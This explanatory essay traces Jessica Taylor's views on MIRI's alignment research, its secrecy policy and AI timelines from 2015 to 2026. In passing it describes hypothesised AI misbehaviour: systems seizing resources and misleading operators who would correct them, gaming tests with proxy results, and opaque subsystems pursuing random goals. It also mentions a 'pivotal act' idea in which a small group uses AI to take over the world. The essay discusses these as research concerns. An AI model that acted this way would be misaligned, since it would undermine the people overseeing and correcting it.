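# How Jessica Taylor's views on AI risk and MIRI's research changed, 2015 to 2026

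## Taylor's work at MIRI and the 2017 argument for its theoretical research

Jessica Taylor is an AI researcher who worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI was early to study AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers, or people in general, want. The problem is most serious for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. After leaving MIRI, Taylor criticised forecasts that AGI is near and MIRI's turn to secrecy, and in 2023 she gave a new explanation of why alignment is difficult. Throughout this work, she considers whether anyone can work out a theory of alignment, how soon AGI will come, and what MIRI's research is worth.

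When Taylor arrived at MIRI, she encountered a pessimistic view of smarter-than-human AI. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) expected smarter-than-human systems to be misaligned by default, where an aligned system is one that reliably pursues beneficial goals. They reasoned that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and if nobody changes the goal along the way. A capable system with almost any goal therefore has an incentive to take resources that people are using and to mislead operators who might want to correct it.

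### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI's main response was a theoretical programme called highly reliable agent design, or agent foundations, which studied how an ideal reasoner should reason and decide, leaving aside how to build one efficiently. Its model was computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can finish that search, but a programmer who understands the idea knows what a practical chess program is approximating and why its shortcuts ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anyone built a system powerful enough to do great harm by solving the wrong problem.

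Much of the programme consists of puzzles where the standard theories of reasoning fail. In one example, a box contains a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Probability theory handles uncertainty about which machine is in the box well, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball comes out. A real reasoner may know every gear and still lack the time to trace the ball's path. This ignorance of what follows from things one already knows is called logical uncertainty, and almost all practical reasoning involves it.

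Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice a good one, has a puzzle about copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a computer program plays against an exact copy of itself, neither program can affect the other, so standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defection. But the two programs must make the same move, so following that recommendation leads to mutual defection, which is worse for both than mutual cooperation. A better theory has to specify what else would be different if a program had chosen differently, and also handle a near-copy that makes the same move only 98 percent of the time.

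The programme also covers reasoning about smarter successors, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge. An AI that designs a smarter replacement cannot predict everything the replacement will do, because if it could, the replacement would be no smarter. It therefore has to trust the replacement on general grounds. The natural one would be that the replacement reasons as the AI does and that this reasoning is sound. This is hard to justify formally because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

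Taylor contributed to this theory by co-writing "Logical Induction" (2016), which gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements with limited computing power. The method also yields a weak form of self-trust. It assigns high probability to a claim on the condition that it will later be confident in that claim, which avoids the contradiction that arises when a system treats its own future proofs as a guarantee of truth. In a public question-and-answer session held by MIRI (2016) that October, Taylor described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone who can take a thorny philosophical problem and break off pieces to formalise. The typical research question had the form "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?", and researchers left practical efficiency for later.

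### Quantilizers and the 2016 agenda

Taylor's quantilizer, from 2015, is a design for an AI agent that limits how far it pushes its goal. An agent told to make as much money as possible on the stock market might crash the market in the process, because nobody wrote "don't crash the market" into its goal. A quantilizer chooses from a trusted source of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks these actions by how well it expects them to serve the goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. This multiplies the probability of any single action by at most 1/q, so the expected harm of any kind the designers overlooked is at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted source. Suppose the human's actions carry an expected harm of 0.001, which could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster with harm 1. With q = 0.01,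 the expected harm is at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. The actual risk may be lower, but a limit of one chance in ten is still high, so the trusted source has to be very safe to begin with. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep expected harm low in this sense.

MIRI acknowledged from the start that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, probably because the risk compounds. With q = 0.01, the multiplier on a harm that depends on two choices in a row can reach 10,000. The larger difficulty is finding a source of actions from which a random action is safe, yet about one in a hundred is good enough to solve the task. That is a lot to ask if no human has managed the task. The idea still draws interest, but in a more recent exchange in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent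 of a related design said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem.

Quantilizers became one item in a larger plan. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed eight research areas for systems that learn from data:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: a system should notice when its training data leave a question open, and ask. In a well-known parable, an army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones and finds that it has learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.
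2. Robust human imitation: a system should imitate people well even at complex and difficult tasks.
3. Informed oversight: a system should act in ways that help a human overseer judge its work accurately.
4. Generalizable environmental goals: a system told to put a sandwich in the room should not hold a photograph of one up to its camera.
5. Conservative concepts: a system told to make screwdrivers should make ordinary ones, and not minuscule ones that happen to pass its test.
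6. Impact measures: a system building a house should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials. A crude penalty on all effects backfires here, since the system could lower its score by finishing the house and keeping the owner out.
7. Mild optimization: a system should stop once it has achieved its goal well enough. Quantilizers belong here.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: a system should have no default incentive to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources.

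Taylor explained in the MIRI session that the list came from asking what research the group would do if it knew that AGI was about 20 years off and would come from technology resembling deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Asked about timelines, Taylor agreed with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, that "transformative" AI had a better than 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. Taylor also said the group had changed subject partly because it was hard to think about alignment at all without thinking about how people might train a learning system to behave well through feedback. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, reported that the institute was splitting its research time between this agenda and the older theoretical one, which therefore needed a defence that somebody working on learning systems could accept.

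### The disagreement with Paul Christiano

Early in 2017 Taylor wrote two posts that tried to make the case for MIRI's theoretical research, and MIRI described them in its newsletter as accounts of its motivations. The January post was about a long-running disagreement between MIRI and Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI who had earlier done research similar to MIRI's. Christiano wanted to learn how to align "messy" AI, the kind that emerges when a training process searches for whatever works, while MIRI wanted "principled" AI, built on theories that people understand as they understand probability.

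Taylor laid out 18 intuitions behind the two positions. Both sides agreed that a highly intelligent system can have a silly goal, and that patching one failure in a badly specified goal usually leads to another. MIRI's side believed that things which look messy often turn out to have simple principles behind them, and that mainstream researchers were hiding their confusions inside black boxes. For example, a neural network trained to predict mathematical truths would handle logical uncertainty somehow, but nobody would learn from it how. Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology. He also thought that because there were few alignment researchers, they should try to build an aligned version of whatever AI technique proves most effective, and keep trying until they succeed or find a clear reason why they cannot.

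Taylor found all 18 at least somewhat compelling, but leaned surprisingly far towards Christiano's views for a MIRI researcher. Taylor remained "somewhat optimistic" about his approach and pessimistic about the alternatives to it, and expected that an AI which served people's everyday, short-range aims could avoid some of the hard problems on MIRI's list, including decision theory. Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory MIRI had built on, replied that both camps were too hopeful. Dai argued that an aligned system will be more complex than an unaligned one because it has to contain human values, and so will take more resources to design and secure. Dai also doubted that research would ever find a single clear obstacle that would settle the debate. The debate remained unsettled, and the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a later interview, still lists many disagreements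 between Christiano and MIRI as messy and imprecise.

### The five-step argument

The February post is the more important of the two because Taylor tried to state MIRI's case in it as an argument with numbered premises. The argument depends on a distinction between top-level and subsystem reasoning. Top-level reasoning is the kind a system's designers understand, typically because they wrote the algorithm. That algorithm produces subsystem reasoning inside the system, and by default the designers don't understand how this reasoning works.

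AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has both. Its designers understood the tree search, the games it played against itself, and the procedure that trained its neural networks. They did not understand what a trained network was doing when it proposed a move, though this may have included some prediction of the move's consequences. Taylor thought the parts they understood explained most of AlphaGo's strength.

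Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that needs too much computation for any real computer. It considers every program that could have generated the data so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and discards those that predict wrongly. The procedure is easy to understand, but some of the programs would contain intelligent reasoners, who could predict the data accurately to serve their own ends. Taylor held that, with enough computation, such reasoners come to dominate the method's predictions, and the simple procedure no longer explains much about what the method predicts.

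Consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions or thoughts by predicting their results. People are good at it, in that they can carry out plans that take years or work out how to write a program, and the AI systems of 2017 were not. A pivotal act is MIRI's term for an action that would end the period in which AI could cause a global catastrophe. With those terms in hand, Taylor's reconstruction runs:

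1. The first AI systems able to carry out a pivotal act will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. Ordinary AI development will not produce good consequentialist reasoning at the top level.
3. In those first systems, therefore, the good consequentialist reasoning will sit in subsystems that nobody understands.
4. Such reasoning will probably come with what amounts to a random goal, and a random goal will not match human interests.
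5. Ordinary development will therefore lead to very powerful systems with the wrong goals, and so to catastrophe.

Taylor saw four possible solutions. First, people could do the long-range planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, though this would take a great deal of human labour and probably produce worse plans. Second, the algorithms that developers would invent anyway might stay understandable. Tree search already handles a small part of logical uncertainty without a full theory of it, and later methods might handle larger parts. Third, MIRI's approach was to discover a simple core of good reasoning and make sure developers build AI around it. Fourth, Christiano's approach was to accept that the planning will happen inside an opaque subsystem and learn how to align it there.

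Taylor stopped short of endorsing the programme as it stood. In Taylor's view, even if a simple core exists, nobody had cleanly argued that decision theory and MIRI's other chosen topics were the right way to look for it. Taylor attributed the choice of topics mostly to intuitions that were "hard to explicitly argue for", and was "somewhat confused" about the grounds for MIRI's strong intuition that future algorithms would not stay understandable. Highly reliable agent design was also never meant to solve the whole of alignment, because a system whose planning is fully transparent still needs the right objective.

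Soares replied to the post by correcting its account of what the theory is for. Taylor had described MIRI as believing in a small core of good reasoning that matters for making AI capable. Soares thought developers could probably build very capable systems without understanding good reasoning at all, and that this was the danger, since such systems would be much harder to align. He added that he would worry less if capability required that understanding. On this reading, MIRI's argument implies that AI built without theory would probably succeed, so its success does not count against the argument.

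Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the post, was most doubtful of the premise that the first systems capable of a pivotal act must be good general planners. He suggested that they might plan only within some domain, as AlphaGo in a sense reasons about the consequences of moves but has no notion of the physical world. Taylor was also "somewhat skeptical" of the premise, and recast it as a question of how much competitive advantage general planning gives a project, and how much careful projects will have for other reasons, such as more money. They disagreed about whether training would produce systems with random goals. Cotton-Barratt's first thought was that selecting for good performance during training would push a system's goal towards something reasonable. Taylor replied that systems with very different final goals will behave alike during training, since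 all of them benefit from doing well, so selection can barely distinguish between them, but allowed that the opposite was at least plausible.

The claim that ordinary development would leave planning in opaque subsystems has held up well. Large language models, which are trained to predict text and now underlie chatbots and AI agents, are a clear example. Their designers understand the training procedure, but the planning happens inside a network that researchers can only partly interpret. But this does not vindicate the search for a simple core. One commenter on the post had expected opaque subsystems to win for a different reason, that they would improve faster by trial and error, and had expected their reasoning to be "a pile of hacks" with no short description. If that is right, there may be no simple core to find.

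### Outside assessments

Later in 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of the programme. He worked outside MIRI but had run into the same difficulty as Taylor. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for highly reliable agent design, and they fell back on the simple argument that people who don't know what they are doing when they build an advanced AI will make mistakes, and that even small mistakes could be disastrous. Dewey accepted much of this but doubted that MIRI's theory was the remedy. He estimated about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help researchers build aligned systems if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10 percent chance once he allowed for the alternatives.

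His main reason was that he could find no case in which anyone had used a complete description of an ideal agent, such as AIXI, to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI is a mathematical definition that builds on Solomonoff induction, and it resembles MIRI's work. Few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic, either. Dewey gave most weight to a rival approach, training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which he took largely from Christiano. Even so, he favoured funding some of MIRI's theoretical work, because hardly anyone else would do it, and thought the institute was about the right size for that.

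Soares replied with an example from software. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that small decision was still causing security holes decades later. Early choices in the design of an AI might likewise be easy to get right at the start and almost impossible to fix later. The example supports caution in general more than it supports studying decision theory. Dai made a fairer objection to Dewey's comparison. He said Christiano's approach had faced perhaps a tenth of the public criticism that MIRI's had, and might look better for that reason alone. Christiano granted that further problems would surface, but he was already writing pseudocode that people could criticise, and he expected many of the problems with his approach to appear in MIRI's programme too.

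The two sides were often discussing different claims, which was part of the trouble. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the case for the programme into four arguments. The most modest, incidental utility, is that the research teaches something useful about safety, whether or not it is more valuable than other research. Deconfusion is the argument that people cannot hope to align advanced AI while they remain so confused about what agents and reasoning are, though resolving that confusion may not require an exact theory. Precise specification requires an exact theory, good enough to build at least one aligned AGI from the ground up. Prediction, the most demanding, requires a theory that lets researchers foresee roughly how any advanced AI will act, including one that somebody else has trained by methods nobody understands.

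A critic of the deconfusion argument can point out that work on ordinary machine learning also makes people less confused, or that an inexact theory won't support the long chain of inferences between it and a working system. Rice and Manheim cite two objections to the demand for an exact theory. One is the suspicion that reasoning is inherently messy, which they take from Taylor's January list of Christiano's intuitions. The other is Dewey's point that an exact theory could still have no use in practice. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics, apparently including Dewey, wrote as if that were the goal.

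In February, Taylor described MIRI's hope as a core of good reasoning that developers would then build AI around, which is closest to precise specification. Rice and Manheim cite Soares's remarks from the same year as an example of deconfusion. Taylor and Soares were colleagues explaining the same programme within a few months of each other, but they gave it different purposes.

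## Taylor's criticism of MIRI's research and secrecy after 2017

Taylor left MIRI in June 2017, a few months after writing the two posts about its theoretical research. By then the institute was already making some of its work private. Taylor wrote little about this until late 2021, then published two long posts and several comments on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI.

### The new research and the reasons for secrecy

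In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI announced that its senior staff had shortened their AI timelines, or estimates of when AGI would be built. More money and talent were entering the field, DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading groups had made AGI their stated goal, and such research was starting to look profitable. AlphaGo's success also suggested that matching people in other areas would take fewer new ideas than MIRI had thought. The change was modest. Researchers disagreed with one another, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

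MIRI planned to spend the year on new, exploratory safety research and to keep it private until at least late 2017. Its staff did not know whether the results might also help people build AGI, and publishing them could bring AGI slightly closer and leave less time for work on alignment. Privacy would also spare researchers from weighing up the risks of every new result. Soares scored MIRI's public progress in earlier years and forecast the next, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable):

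| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and how a reasoner should learn about a world it is part of | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance (staying safe despite design mistakes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification (giving a system the right goal) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom two rows cover most of the 2016 agenda on learning systems, which had produced little by then. Soares was scoring his own institute, and his forecasts had been wrong before. He had predicted a 1 for Vingean reflection in 2016 and then gave it a 4. Even so, MIRI was expecting a drop in its public output well before Taylor complained of one.

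Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI's research would be nondisclosed by default. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Developers train most modern AI by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and the resulting systems are hard to understand. He wrote that MIRI was looking for a different foundation that people could understand from the start, and that its engineers would write software to test the theorists' intuitions. He did not expect any of this to compete with ordinary machine learning at practical tasks.

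The aim was deconfusion, which Soares explained with the example of infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians got confused when they asked what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. A student today can avoid that confusion because Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts. Soares thought that terms such as "optimization" were still as poorly understood as "infinity" had been, and that nobody could safely aim a very powerful AI at a task while thinking in such terms.

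He argued for secrecy largely because it is hard to predict where a new concept will lead. Interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, makes results more trustworthy but can't make a neural network run faster, so publishing it is harmless. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself either, but researchers relied on it when they discovered machine learning. A successful theory of alignment might resemble either one. MIRI's researchers knew this and had been avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private.

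Soares also believed that outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's early results to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. He admitted that the policy would make recruiting harder, prevent researchers elsewhere from building on the work or correcting it, and give donors less evidence that it deserved support. He called these drawbacks substantial but expected the policy to speed up research significantly overall.

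Soares noted that the danger of helping AI developers matters less if AGI is close, because there would be less time for anyone to turn a theoretical insight into a more capable system. Taylor thought AGI was much further off than MIRI's leaders did, so on this point MIRI's argument for secrecy is stronger under her timeline than under theirs.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Taylor's first post, in October 2021, was *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with close links to MIRI that ran workshops on reasoning. According to Taylor, many researchers were working on secret projects in 2017, and MIRI told staff not even to ask one another what they were working on, because a colleague on a secret project might have to admit it. They were to talk to an executive instead, who would put people with similar projects in touch. In December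 Taylor published a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, which identified the executive as Soares. (An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread.)

This rule fits badly with the reasons MIRI gave for nondisclosure a year later. One advantage Soares claimed was that researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before sharing it more widely. A rule against asking colleagues about their work discourages that sharing. However, Taylor had left by the 2018 announcement and could not report from experience on how the later policy worked.

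One commenter pointed out that such rules are ordinary in military and intelligence work, where even people with a security clearance can't discuss a project unless each has a need to know. Taylor agreed that some secrecy between colleagues could be reasonable, for example about which techniques a project was combining. But this rule hid only who was on a secret project, and nobody could work out an AI technique from that. Taylor inferred that the rule had some other purpose, such as controlling people by isolating them, though perhaps nobody had planned it.

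Taylor's objection to the rule itself is a good one, especially as MIRI had already told the public it was doing private research. The inference about motive is much weaker. As another commenter argued, an organisation may be wise to set up secrecy rules before it has a dangerous secret, because by the time it knows it has one, it may be too late. Rules written before anyone knows what they will need to protect are likely to be clumsy. Someone else suggested that researchers might have found silence easier than working out what they were allowed to say, but Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory.

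The restrictions also covered talk about timelines. Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, but was told that discussing this openly would make AGI come sooner. Taylor later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor complained that people constantly urged staff to consider the possible harm of publishing, but not its possible benefits or the harm of concealment. Taylor thought this was a losing strategy, because safety research has to stay ahead of research that makes AI more powerful, and MIRI was putting secrecy before a decent pace of work.

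A disagreement about strategy lay behind this. Taylor had suggested trying to persuade people at DeepMind to care about alignment. Taylor recalled that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called the idea naive and thought it reasonable for MIRI to develop precursors of AGI itself, in competition with such companies. Soares later said he had meant that persuasion might take too long, even if it could work. But Taylor recalled him calling it intractable, and added that one written argument can reach many people. MIRI's public plans were more cooperative than this exchange suggests. In its 2017 update, MIRI reported that it was working on a research project with DeepMind and intended to write up its view of the alignment problem as a starting point for discussion with leading AI groups.

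Taylor also said MIRI had a "world-saving plan". Soares often said that people needed a plan that worked backwards from a future without AI risk. In Taylor's example of such a plan, a narrow AI would design nanotechnology, which would make it possible to upload a human mind to a computer, and a small group including the uploaded human could then take over the world. This is one version of what MIRI calls a pivotal act.

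Soares answered that Taylor was truthfully reporting events as Taylor remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood. He said the nanotechnology proposal was his best concrete idea at the time and that he had never had much confidence in it. He wrote that the point of having a concrete plan isn't to believe that it will work. He also didn't think that MIRI in particular had to carry it out. He urged every AGI research team to think about pivotal acts, and by "we" he had meant humanity. Taylor replied that the post had offered the plan only as an example and had not specified which group would act. After this clarification, the two accounts are close. MIRI's leaders were thinking about how a small group might use AI to end the danger, but they had no settled plan for doing so.

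### Claims that outsiders could not check

Taylor's more serious charge was that secrecy had made it impossible to tell whether MIRI knew anything worth hiding. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor recalled Soares saying that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available and that someone only had to put them together. He wouldn't say how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged Taylor to work it out. Taylor, who had a master's degree from Stanford and had studied machine learning there, considered the task absurdly difficult. Soares later replied that he had not meant to call the claim probable, and had not thought either of them was likely to find a working design.

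Several commenters thought Taylor was being asked to sketch a design that was bound to fail and use its faults to guide research. That is a sensible exercise, but as Taylor pointed out, it could not have supported the original claim, because the history of AI is full of designs that didn't work.

Taylor thought that secret knowledge could sometimes be verified. Mathematicians in the 15th and 16th centuries kept their methods secret but proved that they had them by winning public contests. MIRI's leaders could have won bets or persuaded people who disagreed with them, but Taylor saw them do neither. Supporters could not judge MIRI's importance, or whether its research was dangerous, because the relevant research was withheld as too dangerous to share. Taylor argued that MIRI was in effect asking researchers and donors to submit to its leaders' authority.

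MIRI had published general reasons for its secrecy, but these showed only that its research might be dangerous. Soares said he was explaining what he believed, not offering an argument that should convince any rational person. He also said that for the moment people had to recognise the progress mostly through abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

Taylor summarized this criticism most clearly in a long comment in December 2021. Taylor thought that 2015 and 2016 had been good years at MIRI, but that things "got bad in 2017" and had not recovered. MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since then, and Taylor did not believe that its private research was as good as its earlier public work. Other people still justified their projects by saying that the projects helped MIRI. A LessWrong moderator had told Taylor in 2018 that the forum was mainly a way to recruit for MIRI.

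Taylor compared this to a market for lemons. Buyers of used cars often can't tell a sound car from a bad one, or "lemon," so they will pay only an average price. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, and bad cars take over the market. Research that nobody can inspect has a similar problem. Supporters can't reward good work over bad, so a group that is making no progress can attract as much money and loyalty as one that is making discoveries. MIRI's supporters were also paying more while seeing less of its research. The institute budgeted $2.1–2.5 million for 2017, up from $1.75 million the year before.

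One could reply that MIRI had a track record. In a separate discussion, a commenter conceded that secrecy lets people lie about their private insights without consequence, but argued that Yudkowsky's public writing had already shown real insight into alignment. That is a reason to trust the researchers' ability, but a donor can infer much less from it about whether a new project on a new subject is succeeding.

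Taylor attached several cautions to the criticism, including that disillusionment might have led Taylor to exaggerate how much MIRI had changed. Taylor had also been a "dissident" in 2017 who tried to gather people into a splinter group, and said that this conflict still had some influence. Taylor's organisation, Median Group, had received funds through an intermediary whose representative said that the group would be more likely to get more if Taylor wrote fewer "accusatory" posts. Taylor had benefited greatly from working at MIRI, and still credited the institute with drawing attention to many of the difficulties of alignment, even if it could not solve them. At least one participant in the discussion, who expected AGI much sooner than Taylor did, agreed that something important had been lost around 2017.

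### What became of the research

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to end soon. Two years later MIRI said it had made "limited progress" in that research, in a statement Taylor quotes in *Occupational Infohazards*. The institute's research leaders were shifting much of their attention to the search for more promising paths. In late 2021 Soares wrote that he knew of no plan with much hope of achieving a very good future.

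This is good evidence for Taylor's view of the private research, because MIRI had every reason to present its own work favourably. But it came out before the 2021 posts, so Taylor can't be credited with predicting it in them. It also doesn't show that secrecy was to blame. Finding an alternative to gradient descent was unlikely to succeed under any policy, and MIRI's older programme on agent foundations, much of it done in public, also fell well short of its aims. Secrecy did mean that outsiders who might have noticed the work was stalling, or suggested a way forward, learned of it only when MIRI chose to tell them.

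MIRI then changed its purpose. Below Soares's 2021 reply, a commenter had complained that MIRI couldn't decide whether it was a research group or an advocacy group. The commenter argued that advocates want everyone to believe a problem is extremely hard, while researchers need to look for ways to make it easy, and may hesitate to do so if their leaders have told the world it is nearly hopeless. Someone answered that MIRI was obviously not an advocacy group, since it had said almost nothing for four years.

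That answer was soon out of date. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy was to address policymakers and the general public, mostly with introductory material, and to build support for regulation. MIRI still wanted to talk to technical experts, partly because only they could hold it to a high standard, which was close to what Taylor had been asking for. But the subject had changed, and a member of its communications staff explained that what MIRI most needed to say was nowhere near the research frontier, such as why people can't just unplug a dangerous AI. The same person admitted that MIRI had never been very good at explaining its research, partly because it deliberately kept the work secret.

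The shift removed much, but not all, of the problem Taylor had described, because outsiders can check an argument about unplugging an AI far more easily than secret research. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an outsider asked for a concrete list of what the institute had produced. An employee replied that secrecy was not the reason MIRI published no complete list. The employee said MIRI wanted to stay free to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one exhaustively, and was looking for donors who would accept that. Such donors have to trust MIRI's judgement, much as donors did in 2018.

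In 2026 a former manager of MIRI's communications team said that MIRI had never stopped doing alignment research, but that this was now a much smaller part of its work than communications and policy. The former manager declined to say how many people were doing the research.

### The 2024 essay on executable philosophy

MIRI had closed its agent foundations team by September 2024, when Taylor published another essay on the institute's work. Taylor now called the programme "unambiguously a failed project" and said that the increase in secrecy had made failure look likely as early as 2017. The essay focuses more on the philosophy behind the research than on secrecy.

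Yudkowsky called this philosophy "executable" in two senses. An analysis of a concept should be precise enough to help someone write a program, and philosophers should reach adequate answers within years or decades, not centuries. He had set out a general way of thinking built on probability theory and the theory of rational choice. MIRI's open problems, such as logical uncertainty and how to describe human values formally, were the gaps in it. If researchers had filled them all, people could have turned any real decision into a well-defined calculation, even if no computer could finish it. Taylor thought this would have been valuable whether or not it led to a safe AI. In Taylor's view, the failure to build a machine that makes everything go well forever teaches very little, because success was never likely.

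Taylor saw two possible explanations for the failure of the philosophical project. Yudkowsky's starting point may have been mostly right, and MIRI went wrong by trying to complete the project with a small team of mathematicians and programmers. Or the starting point may have been wrong, and the project needed a different philosophy. The writer David Chapman holds a more radical view, that no formal system can cover everything and people always need informal judgement to decide when and how to use one. Taylor accepted that this is true now, but not that it always will be. She suggested that better concepts of agency might come from studying deep learning systems or from reading older philosophers such as Kant.

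According to Taylor, Wei Dai had doubted even earlier that a small technical team could finish the job. Dai has since described such confidence as one of Yudkowsky's harmful influences on the field, saying that alignment researchers came to believe they could solve all the necessary philosophical problems while building a safe AI. He regretted that he had perhaps not argued hard enough against such beliefs, and said one reason was that MIRI's interest in decision theory had favoured his own ideas.

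Others thought Taylor's verdict was too sweeping. One commenter agreed that MIRI's programme had failed, but thought it was odd to abandon a tradition at least as old as the idea of the computer because one institute had not completed it in about ten years. Another said that roughly ten people had done far better in that time than anyone should have expected, and promised to support similar efforts elsewhere, such as those of Orthogonal, a newer agent foundations research organisation.

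A theory is needed whether or not MIRI was able to supply one. The former communications manager argued in 2026 that people will eventually need a technical solution to alignment even if governments halt AI development, because nobody wants the halt to last forever. After leaving MIRI early that year, the former manager began working with the researcher John Wentworth on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. At first this meant more study than new research, to fill gaps in the former manager's technical background. Another of the former manager's tasks for the year was to write up Wentworth's thinking, much of which he had never properly written down.

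## Taylor's argument against short AI timelines and how it has fared

In July 2019, two years after leaving MIRI, Taylor published the essay "The AI Timelines Scam" on LessWrong. She argued that people gain from forecasting AGI within a decade or two whether or not the evidence supports it, so these short timelines would be common even if AGI were far away.

The essay opens with an unnamed AI organisation. Its members believed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years and that many of their reasons had to stay secret, because anyone who learned them could build AGI sooner. Taylor thought outsiders were right to be suspicious of a claim they could not test.

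### Why people might predict AGI too soon

The simplest pressure is money, because a project that promises a great result soon is easier to fund than one that promises it in 50 years. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain on computers. Its founder, Henry Markram, had suggested in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, and the European Union backed the project, which was budgeted at about a billion euros. Nobody had simulated a human brain by the summer of 2019, when Taylor's essay appeared.

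Fear of a rival has a similar effect. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. The project alarmed Americans, and the Defense Department and US companies responded with expensive programmes. The Japanese project missed most of its goals.

Researchers also pressured critics by telling them to offer a solution or keep quiet. Taylor pointed to the treatment of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the promises of early AI in the 1960s, and of Gary Marcus, a psychologist who argues that deep learning alone won't produce general intelligence. The demand is unreasonable, since a person can see that a bridge will fall without knowing how to build a better one. Critics also can't look for flaws in a forecast when the reasons for it are secret.

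To show that these pressures mattered, Taylor cited a survey in which 73 percent of technology executives expected the "singularity", or runaway progress driven by AI, within ten years. But Taylor explicitly did not claim that most people with short timelines were knowingly lying, or that AGI within 20 years was impossible. In the comments, Taylor also rejected the idea that if business leaders are wrong about timelines, the opposite of their view must be right.

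The main weakness of the argument is that knowing people have a reason to exaggerate how soon AI will arrive isn't enough to work out how far off their forecasts are. That requires a better forecast based on the technical evidence. Taylor left this largely to Marcus, and asked in the comments whether, if it was "already widely known that deep learning can't do reasoning", that wasn't a reason to doubt short timelines.

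The example of Marcus was also more complicated than the essay suggested. One person whose tweets Taylor had quoted replied that the quotation lacked context. This person was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus and thought he was sometimes too optimistic about reaching it fairly soon. Taylor apologised and added a note. Another commenter thought researchers were annoyed because Marcus seemed to be claiming credit for ideas that many of them already held. Taylor replied that such criticism still distorted the debate towards short timelines, whatever its motive. That may be true, but people who tell Marcus to be more constructive aren't necessarily defending a belief that AGI is near.

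### Scott Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the best-known reply. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic but objected to using words such as "scam" and "lie" for what might be honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. He later developed the point in the post "Against Lie Inflation".

Taylor answered with the case of Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge pyramid scheme. Taylor didn't know how conscious Madoff was of lying, but the scheme worked the same way regardless. Another commenter added that Charles Ponzi had started with a plausible business idea and may have been too committed to back out by the time he found out that it couldn't work. These are good examples of fraud without a clear moment of deceit. However, a pyramid scheme pays old investors with new investors' money, so anyone who sees its accounts can tell that it must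 collapse, whereas a forecast that attracts money may still be correct.

Alexander's second objection was that Taylor had looked for bias on one side only. Most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked for nonprofits, not technology companies. He compared the essay to one listing all the reasons people might be fooled into supporting the Democratic Party, without mentioning similar reasons for supporting the Republicans. He thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, so readers should not change their minds because of this one. He also complained that Taylor did not try to estimate which bias was stronger. He suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing.

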